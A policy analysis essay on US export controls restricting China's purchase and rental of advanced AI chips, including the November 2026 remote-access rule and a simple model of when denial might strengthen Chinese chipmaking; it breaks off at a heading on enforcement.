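# Would cutting off cloud access slow or strengthen Chinese AI? Why the effect of US chip and cloud controls is uncertain, and how to find out

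## What US chip and cloud controls restrict, and why their effect is disputed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires companies to get a licence before sending a controlled item to a controlled destination or customer, and it may refuse one. For four years these rules mainly covered transfers of the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in someone else's data centre, and several of China's largest technology companies did. BIS moved to restrict that practice in November 2026. Analysts disagree about whether such a cut-off slows Chinese AI or strengthens it by driving Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers.

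### What an AI chip does, and how US rules measure it

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 and Huawei's Ascend line. Developers need these chips both to train a model and to run it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how training works. A model is a program made of a long series of mathematical operations, and numbers called weights set how heavily the results of those operations count. At first the model's output is close to meaningless. Developers then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly measures the quality of the output and adjusts the weights. For the most advanced models, this takes large clusters of chips working together. The resulting weights are valuable because rivals can often read about the rest of the design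 or reverse-engineer it.

After training, a model uses its finished weights to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs enough chips to answer all of them. A chip shortage can therefore force developers to train fewer or smaller models, or keep them from offering a good model widely.

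The main yardstick in the US rules is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS (2023) defined as

$$\mathrm{TPP} = 2 \times \mathrm{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the operation D = A × B + C, a multiplication followed by an addition. The 2 is there because the industry counts that as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication, and it stops a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because its maker quotes a speed for shorter numbers: 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to a TPP of 4,800.

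A data-centre chip needs a full licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Since 2023, chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 have also needed one if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, a rough sign of advanced manufacturing. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold. It must mean the 1,600 threshold, which implies a TPP just under 16,000 for both chips. Their TPPs are alike because they use the same logic die. The H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at running models, but the TPP formula doesn't include memory.

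### Why a rule about shipping misses a customer who rents

Cloud companies sell the use of chips in their data centres, by the hour or under contracts that can last for years. Customers upload code and data, then download the results. Computing power used this way, without owning or holding the chips, is called rented compute; the term in US rules is remote access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, observes that some uses still require the chip to be on the spot, such as autonomous weapons or split-second battlefield decisions. Renting is enough for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial purposes.

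Export law developed around physical shipments. A Latham & Watkins client alert, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), describes how BIS tried to apply it to the cloud. In 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2014 it advised that using software on a provider's servers, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. BIS was answering narrow questions and did not intend either opinion as a complete set of cloud rules. But the same reasoning easily extends to a developer in Hangzhou who rents Nvidia chips that a Malaysian company lawfully imported. The chips stay in Malaysia, and only data travels to China, including the model weights the developer produced for itself.

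Renting chips is also different from using a finished American model. Someone in China who sends questions to an American chatbot, directly or through software, gets only answers. The weights stay with the American developer, who can alter the model or close the account. A company that rents chips to train a model keeps that model, and can copy it and run it anywhere, including on chips inside China, after the rental contract ends. Using a finished model can still help a developer build its own, because it can train on the finished model's answers, a practice called distillation. But a government could sensibly restrict either chip rental or the use of finished models and permit the other.

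### How a Chinese company can get the use of US chips

Chinese companies can legally buy controlled chips if BIS licenses the sale. From October 2022 BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for the most powerful chips, but since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some of them, including the H200, case by case. These chips stay in China for the rest of their working lives, and the US government has little control over how their owners use them.

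Smugglers get restricted hardware into China without a licence. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites investigative reports of smuggling operations in which some bulk orders exceeded $100 million and included complete servers as well as chips.

As far as outsiders can tell, renting chips in third countries has mattered most for the leading Chinese developers. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. BIS could have stopped this by attaching conditions about remote customers to chip export licences, but for years it did not.

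Export controls have given the US government much less power over cloud access inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to an American data centre, nothing is exported, even if the data centre's owner has a foreign parent, so the government cannot attach conditions to an export licence. Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably do rent chips in the United States, though public information is thin, and guesses that they prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If that guess is right, a rule that blocked only rentals in third countries would push some Chinese customers towards US data centres, where American agencies can monitor them more easily.

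Chinese companies have also tried buying chips through foreign subsidiaries for their own data centres outside China. The law treats this as a purchase, even though, as with renting, the chips are abroad and the users may be in Beijing. BIS has required a licence for such purchases since 17 November 2023. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement on 31 May 2026, after exporters asked whether it still applied.

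### The rules from October 2022 to October 2026

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted sales to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Buyers could evade these restrictions. In 2015, for example, the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* recounts that shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university kept building leading supercomputers with Intel's latest chips.

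On 7 October 2022 BIS stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian buyers in China and restricted the most powerful AI chips for all of them. The stated aim was to hold back Chinese military modernisation and surveillance. The rules also covered chip-design software, the machines that make advanced chips, and American components for those machines. A chip was restricted only if it had a TPP (a measure of processing power) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800 for China, with links of 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, and sold them legally.

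BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, introduced the performance-per-area measure, extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, and for the first time tied a control to where a customer has its headquarters. Exporters now needed a licence for controlled chips almost anywhere in the world if a company with a Chinese parent was a party to the sale. BIS worried that Chinese companies would set up data centres abroad and train their models there. But a company that rents computing in someone else's data centre is not a party to the sale of the chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that Chinese companies could still rent from providers based outside China, including American ones. BIS knew this too, and in the text of the October rules it asked the public what further rules might be needed for customers who develop large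 models on rented infrastructure.

The Biden administration made its last attempt at such controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed American models, to any country, and it included limited measures on cloud access. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Most of it remained formally in force until November 2026.

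Later in 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed companies. China retaliated against both this extension and US tariffs with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the extension on hold.

The United States loosened its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sold to customers in China, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and must name remote users with Chinese parent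 companies. An independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped of that product to customers in the United States. Permission does not guarantee a sale, and Tan described Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s for use at home but would probably be refused the same chip for its subsidiary in Malaysia. Yet it could rent the stronger B200 from a Malaysian data centre. In May 2026, Tan called such rentals perfectly legal. BIS has since taken a harsher view of some past arrangements, on grounds that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

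Congress had also been working on legislation to control renting directly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect. In March, a companion bill with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors was in the Senate Banking Committee. The act would let BIS require licences for remote access as well as exports, so it would cover data centres both inside the United States and abroad. It would not itself forbid any rental, and BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict. BIS acted before Congress did, issuing a rule in November 2026 that applies to the chips going into data centres.

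### Two stories about what denial does

One view is that the controls slow Chinese AI in the short term by making chips scarce. Chinese developers who lose American chips cannot quickly find as many good ones elsewhere, because Chinese factories do not make enough of them. Switching also takes a lot of work, since most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers who leave it have to redo solutions to many hard problems that CUDA already solves for free. Until domestic supply catches up, Chinese companies train fewer and smaller models, try fewer ideas and serve fewer users, while their American rivals keep adding chips. People who hold this view think the next few years matter most, so even a modest delay is worthwhile. Since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, they see little sense in refusing to sell a chip to a customer who can then rent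 it.

Critics argue that, in the long term, cutting off access to American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not win on their own. As CSIS summarized the argument in 2022, Chinese designers could not get orders because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve their products because they had too few orders to reach economies of scale. (One securities firm estimated that Nvidia then made 95% of AI chip sales in China.) Without foreign chips, the money would go to domestic firms, which could spend it on better designs, and Chinese programmers would have a reason to build an alternative to CUDA. Beijing adds to domestic demand by requiring technology companies to use more Chinese chips. On this view, China would eventually have a chip industry that Washington could not shut down and that might also sell to other countries. If Chinese developers could keep renting,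 some of their demand would stay on American hardware, and the United States could still threaten to cut off their access.

Both accounts can be correct, because they concern different dates. A developer loses rented compute on the day the provider closes the account. Expanding chip production takes years, because factories must be built, equipped and brought up to volume production, and the software has to mature as well. A cut-off might leave Chinese AI with less computing power in 2027 but more in 2034 than it would otherwise have had. The crossover would come between those dates, when the extra Chinese chips made only because of the cut-off supply as much computing power as the cut-off still takes away.

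This moment may never arrive. In 2022 CSIS accepted the critics' reasoning but argued that the October rules addressed it by also denying China the machines needed to make advanced chips, which money alone cannot replace. The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which had made it on older machines by exposing each complicated pattern in several simpler steps. So the controls on machinery have gaps, or at least leave room for workarounds. But one phone processor is weak evidence of whether China can make large AI chips by the million, as the long-term argument requires.

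The argument that controls strengthen Chinese AI also requires that they caused the growth of China's chip industry. China was buying chipmaking equipment far beyond normal demand before the October 2022 rules because it expected something like them, and it would presumably have kept building up its industry anyway. By the time BIS turned to rented compute, Chinese firms had lived with four years of chip controls and already had strong reasons to want domestic chips. Ending the rentals adds to that pressure, and only the growth caused by the added pressure would be an effect of ending them.

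## Stating the question: which capability, by when, compared with what

Published assessments of the controls contradict one another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that they may even be speeding it up, while AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits them with giving the United States a commanding position in AI hardware. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. No one can answer "Do the controls work?" without specifying the outcome, the date, the baseline (what would have happened without the control) and whether the aim is a weaker China or a better-off United States.

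### The outcome

In July 2025, AI Frontiers reached a different conclusion for each outcome it examined. It found a large effect on chipmaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas China reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. AI Frontiers found little effect on the quality of the best models, because Chinese and American models scored about equally well on standard tests. The evidence on deployment was mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused.

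A chip shortage can affect these outcomes differently, because a developer can put its best chips into a single training run and make its users wait. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, published by the American law and economics centre ICLE, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that training a model achieves almost nothing by itself, and that the economic and military gains come from running it at scale. If Patel is right, a control could leave Chinese models as good as American ones and still achieve most of what its supporters want.

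Military use is the official reason for the controls and the hardest outcome to observe. The Chinese military can presumably get chips ahead of commercial users, so a national shortage may affect it last. If so, ending cloud rentals could hurt ByteDance badly while having little effect on the military.

### The date

Huawei's recent history shows how much a verdict on the controls depends on when it is made. In 2020 the United States cut the company off from most advanced chips. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that Huawei's worldwide revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 the company told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. In August it launched the Mate60 Pro, the phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre processor, and analysts with ties to its suppliers soon reported expected sales of 60 million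 phones in 2024. The controls looked devastating in early 2023 and less effective by the autumn, though 60 million was still a quarter of the 2019 figure.

Changing the outcome as well as the date seems to flip the sign. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that wants the controls rethought, puts Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market at 34% in 2024, two percentage points higher than in 2018. So Huawei lost most of its phone business and gained ground in telecom equipment under the same set of controls. (The telecom figure only compares before with after. Huawei's share might have risen further if the United States had left it alone.)

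Which date matters depends on how soon AI will transform economies and armies. In early 2025, ICLE compared two forecasts. If the transformation comes within two or three years, denying China chips reduces what it can do in the period that matters. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue and helped Chinese ones. Patel similarly expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run, unless AI has important effects first.

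A stockpile can also delay the effect of a control. Huawei bought huge numbers of chips while it still legally could, and used them to supply parts of its business for years. Rented computing time can't be stockpiled, so the full loss from ending rentals would be felt almost at once, before Chinese factories have had time to respond. A study of the first year would therefore measure the policy when it is most effective.

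### The baseline

SMIC's progress looks like a failure of the controls or a success, depending on the comparison. According to CSIS, the Biden administration wanted its October 2022 rules to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nanometres. SMIC instead got better at 7 nanometres, so the rules failed against that goal. AI Frontiers compares the real SMIC with one that had been free to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would then probably have bought many more with state money and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. The real SMIC is far behind that hypothetical one, so by this comparison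 the controls look like a success.

The comparison with an imagined SMIC is the right kind, but only its first step, the blocked machine, is on record. The later purchases, extra subsidies and engineering success are informed guesses, and a reader who doubts any of them will estimate a smaller effect.

The November 2026 rule needs a narrower baseline than this, one in which China still faces the existing controls on chips and chipmaking machines but can keep renting computing power through the cloud. The baseline should also include Beijing's own policies. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing has allowed some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also takes a minimum amount of domestic ones, under a "70:30" ratio. Chinese companies would therefore be moving some of their demand to domestic chips even if they kept all their rental contracts.

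### A weaker China or a better-off United States

American officials have described the aim inconsistently. According to CSIS, in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. A lead depends on American progress as well as Chinese, so a policy could slow both countries and leave it unchanged. Tang and Tran think the decision to license H200 sales left it unclear whether Washington means to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it grows. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it spoke of both closing off a way around existing restrictions and promoting American technology worldwide. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes another aim, held by supporters of looser sales, of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. For these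 supporters, keeping a customer is a success even if Chinese AI grows faster as a result.

Policies that weaken China can also hurt the United States. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing Chinese customers would reduce American chipmakers' revenue, and with it the research spending that keeps them ahead. ITIF also estimates that American companies lost $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. But *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025) counts Apple and Nvidia among the major beneficiaries of the same controls, since Huawei had been competing with both. ICLE adds that if China no longer gets chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war there, which would badly damage the American economy.

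The effect on Chinese computing power is enough to judge the controls if the only goal is to weaken China. Judging whether they make the United States better off also requires weighing that effect against lost revenue and any leverage and intelligence that continued access would provide.

### A small model of the crossover

A simple model shows how the short-term loss and the long-term gain fit together. It takes usable computing power as the outcome and continued renting as the baseline, and it needs three quantities:

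- *r* is the share of Chinese computing power that companies rent and would lose.
- *s* is the share of that loss that they replace from other sources.
- *I(t)* is induced output: computing power from Chinese chips that exist only because of the denial, *t* years after it begins, as a share of baseline computing power in that year.

Chinese companies lose *r*, get back *rs*, and so remain short by *r*(1 − *s*). The net effect is

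$$N(t) = I(t) - r(1-s).$$

While *N* is negative, denial leaves China with less computing power than it would have had. The crossover time is when *N* reaches zero.

Each chip should count only once. A smuggled or licensed chip belongs in *s*, as does a domestic chip that would otherwise have sat idle. A chip that a Chinese factory makes only because of the denial belongs in *I(t)*. If ByteDance outbids another Chinese company for a domestic chip, that chip belongs in neither, because the national total stays the same.

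For a worked example, assume that *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. The loss is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18% of Chinese computing power. Assume also that domestic chips supply half the total, that every source would have grown by 60% a year at baseline, and that domestic output grows by 70% a year under denial. All of these numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the model works; estimates of the real rented share and of induced output come later. Domestic output gains on its own baseline by a factor of 1.7/1.6 each year, so

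$$I(t) = 0.5\left[\left(\frac{1.7}{1.6}\right)^{t} - 1\right].$$

Setting this equal to 0.18 gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 1.36}{\ln (1.7/1.6)} \approx 5.1.$$

The crossover comes after about five years. If denial raises domestic growth to 80% a year instead, it comes after about two and a half years. The table gives the net effect as a percentage of baseline computing power.

| Years after the cut-off | Denial adds no domestic output | Domestic output grows 70% a year | Domestic output grows 80% a year |
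|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| 1 | −18 | −15 | −12 |
| 3 | −18 | −8 | +3 |
| 5 | −18 | 0 | +22 |
| 7 | −18 | +8 | +46 |

If two people accept every number in the 70% column and want only a weaker China, the one who cares about the third year should favour the cut-off and the one who cares about the seventh should oppose it.

Domestic chips supply half the total in this example, so offsetting an 18% loss of the total requires domestic output to end up 36% above what it would have been anyway. This is the 1.36 in the formula. If a shortage of chipmaking machines already limits domestic output, denial adds nothing to it, *I(t)* stays at zero and the crossover never comes. The crossover also never comes if denial raises domestic output but the gain levels off at, say, 20%.

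The model's weakest point is that it treats its inputs as independent. If Chinese companies replaced 70% of the loss instead of 40%, the remaining gap would be 9%, and at 70% domestic growth the crossover would come in less than three years. But companies that can replace most of what they lose with smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, so domestic growth would probably not reach 70%. Anyone who assumes a smaller loss in this model should usually assume less induced growth too.

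An 18% gap in computing power does not mean that Chinese AI is 18% worse. How much a loss of computing power slows AI has to be estimated separately, and so does the discount for domestic chips that developers find harder to use.

### Why cumulative computing power crosses over later

The crossover in the table compares computing power in a single year. By that point in the 70% case, Chinese developers have spent about five years with less computing power than they would have had without the cut-off. Their running total since the cut-off catches up only when the later surplus equals the earlier shortfall. With continuous growth at the assumed rates, that happens just under seven years after the cut-off in the 70% case and about four years after it in the 80% case.

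In the 70% case, the yearly shortfall shrinks from the first day as a percentage of total computing power, but that total grows by 60% a year, so the absolute amount of missing computing power keeps rising for about three years. The same growth then helps the running total catch up faster, because each year's computing power is much larger than that of the years before. If total computing power stayed flat and the percentages were the same, the running total would take almost ten years to catch up.

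Yearly computing power limits how many users a country can serve and how large a model it can train that year. The running total is a better guide to how many experiments its researchers have been able to try. Neither figure gives extra weight to early years, so if the next three years will decide the competition, the relevant comparison is computing power in those years rather than either crossover.

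### Errors in reading the evidence

China can keep making progress even if the controls slow it down, and the most common mistake is to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. In the 70% case, Chinese computing power three years after the cut-off is almost 3.8 times what it was before, compared with 4.1 times without the cut-off. Someone watching only China would see rapid growth in each of those years and might well call the policy useless, because they couldn't observe the growth that would have happened without it.

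Brookings took DeepSeek as evidence that American rules had pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of limited computing power. That may well be true, but we can't tell whether the rules sped up Chinese AI without knowing what the same engineers would have built with more chips. ICLE points out that engineers who spend their time on efficiency are not spending it on something else. CSIS makes a similar point about the Mate60 Pro, arguing that Chinese progress can prove that controls are missing some of their goals without proving them strategically useless. The phone is also poor evidence about the October 2022 rules, since SMIC had been working on the manufacturing process for its chip since at least early 2020.

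Allen adds a comparison with solar cells and electric vehicles. The United States put no export controls on solar manufacturing equipment, and China came to dominate the industry. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers that grew up around it also sell to Tesla's Chinese rivals. This is good evidence that open access doesn't reliably keep China dependent, but it is weaker evidence about rentals. Tesla's suppliers learned by making parts for Tesla, and Allen expects Chinese companies to take apart any advanced technology they can buy. A developer in Beijing who rents a chip in Malaysia has no physical access to it, and so learns little about how to make one.

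It is also easy to credit the controls with delays that have other causes. BIS had allowed applications to sell H200s to China since January 2026, but Lutnick confirmed on 22 April that Nvidia had sold none there. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, he said the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. If so, American licensing did not cause the shortage of H200s in China that spring. AI Frontiers similarly attributes some of the idle capacity in Chinese data centres to bad management by state-owned companies. It also raises the possibility, on what it admits is weak evidence, that the controls led these companies to buy chips for political reasons.

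Comparisons between industries have a related problem. The US tends to control the things that China finds hardest to make, so slow progress in a controlled industry might come from the control or from the difficulty. Allen cites analysts at Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, who thought in September 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. Allen concludes that technical difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do. But this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of controls, so it can't show whether the controls had any effect.

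The remaining error is to forget what China had decided to do before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an earlier paper by Allen, traces the goal of semiconductor self-sufficiency to a Chinese government plan of 2006. A roadmap of September 2015 set dated targets, including Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030. If a Chinese company produces such a machine in 2029, it will be on a schedule that Beijing set before the American controls existed, though many commentators will call it a result of those controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours the controls, likewise stresses that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance came before them.

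Spending figures fit this account fairly well. CSIS found that the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls began, with some slowing since 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, growth should have picked up when they began. CSIS warns that the data cannot settle the matter, because they leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be among the most important, and because Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines, which may have held back orders for domestic ones. One of its examples is also weaker than it looks, because the $1.3 billion in state support that the equipment maker Naura got in 2021 came before the Biden administration's controls but after the first Trump administration's measures against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC.

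Export controls can still speed up a localization policy that predates them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made the Chinese effort more unified and urgent, and Allen accepts part of this. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, but it feared future ones. Allen reads cases like this as strong evidence that the controls made Chinese companies want domestic suppliers more. These cases don't show that those suppliers improved faster.

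YMTC acted after seeing what happened to ZTE, so its response is an effect of American controls as a whole, not of any later rule on YMTC. The same distinction applies to rentals. The House first voted to bring remote access under export controls in September 2024, so Chinese companies had two years to prepare for losing it. Orders they placed with Huawei in that time may be a response to the threat, which would have remained if BIS had not acted in November 2026. Those orders belong in the baseline for judging the rule. Counting them as induced output would make the crossover look closer than it is.

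## Checking what the November 2026 rule on rented chips cuts off

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant, before American AI chips go into certain data centres abroad. It does not forbid Chinese companies to rent American AI chips. How much Chinese developers lose therefore depends on which data centres need a licence, how many licences BIS grants, and whether BIS can find out who is using a chip in Malaysia.

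### Who needs a licence

Under the main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them between foreign countries or foreign owners, if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. (The text says "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order on terminology.) The same requirement covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule classifies customers by where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters, so it treats the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese.

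US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an exporter cannot escape the requirement by not asking. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rule also presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it.

The duty continues after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre imports chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba in large quantities, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the duty. US export law normally ignores foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

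BIS has committed to reviewing applications under the rule case by case. In January it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy chips for use outside China. Unless BIS has since relaxed that policy, a Chinese company now has a better chance, on paper, of renting a chip in Malaysia than of buying one there. Without changing the rule's text, BIS could make it close to a ban by refusing nearly every application, or close to a registration scheme by granting most of them.

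Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement alone, if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to serve Chinese customers with them on a large scale. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system on countries that tolerate evasion.

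Another part of the rule, unrelated to renting, makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories without a licence. This closes off one way Chinese companies might have replaced the computing power they lose.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS could still revise it before the licence deadline.

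### How many chips make a significant volume

BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The B200 manages about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. (Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only if it can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The US measure does not count that trick.) The threshold is then

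$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 330 \text{ B200s}.$$

Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so four racks fall below the threshold and five exceed it. Because BIS set the threshold as a fixed amount of TPP, fewer chips of each new generation will be needed to reach it.

Commercial deals are far larger than this. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) describes 68.4 megawatts of capacity that Bridge Data Centres, a large Asian operator, had set aside for a single tenant. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, needs about 2 kilowatts, that is enough for about 34,000 chips, or about 45 times the threshold if they were all H100s and about 100 times if they were all B200s. The tenant was a cloud company with several customers, so a single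 Chinese developer may not have used all of it. But even a fifteenth of that capacity would have been well over the threshold. A major Chinese developer would have trouble staying under it at one site.

BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It does not seem to add up chips rented from several unconnected providers, so a customer could use many sites to stay under the threshold. This would help less with training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and a developer can't easily spread the run over unconnected buildings. It would help more with answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the finished model independently. The threshold should therefore restrict training more than it restricts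 serving users. If Dylan Patel is right that the economic and military gains come from running models at scale, the threshold is weaker against the more valuable use.

It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese start-ups with 700 H100s each and need no licence. If it adds them together, the same data centre would be nine times over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and how use is added up, and advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

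### The exception for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows each user, do not need a licence because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. That seems right about the systems themselves, but ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommenders and also train some of China's best language models, and the same chips can switch between the two tasks.

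To rely on the exception, a data centre operator therefore has to know what its customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is. Operators can see some signs of this, such as how heavily the chips are working and how much data they exchange, but these signs don't always distinguish one large model from another. A customer's written assurance is the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable. Even honest use of the exception reduces the rule's effect, because a company that keeps its recommenders on rented Nvidia chips can use other chips in China for language models.

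### Data centres inside the United States

Chinese companies can still rent the same chips from data centres in the United States. The rule's main provision covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. BIS's regulations define a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. Selling Nvidia chips to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so "wherever located" can only mean anywhere outside the United States. This reading matches the rule's summary, which refers to "overseas data centers", and BIS's announcement, which said the aim was to stop customers from getting around the controls through "data centers in third countries".

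BIS can do little about American data centres on its own authority. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions that supplying computing capacity is not an export still stand in part. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the November rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it. The rule does this by controlling exported chips instead of the computing service. BIS regulations also forbid Americans to knowingly support foreign weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a cloud provider could break that ban without exporting anything. Providing computing for ByteDance's ordinary commercial training would not break it. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap.

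Until Congress passes the bill, the November rule may push some Chinese rentals into the United States, as Tan's guess implies. That may suit American intelligence agencies, but it would leave Chinese developers with the computing power that the rule was supposed to deny them.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

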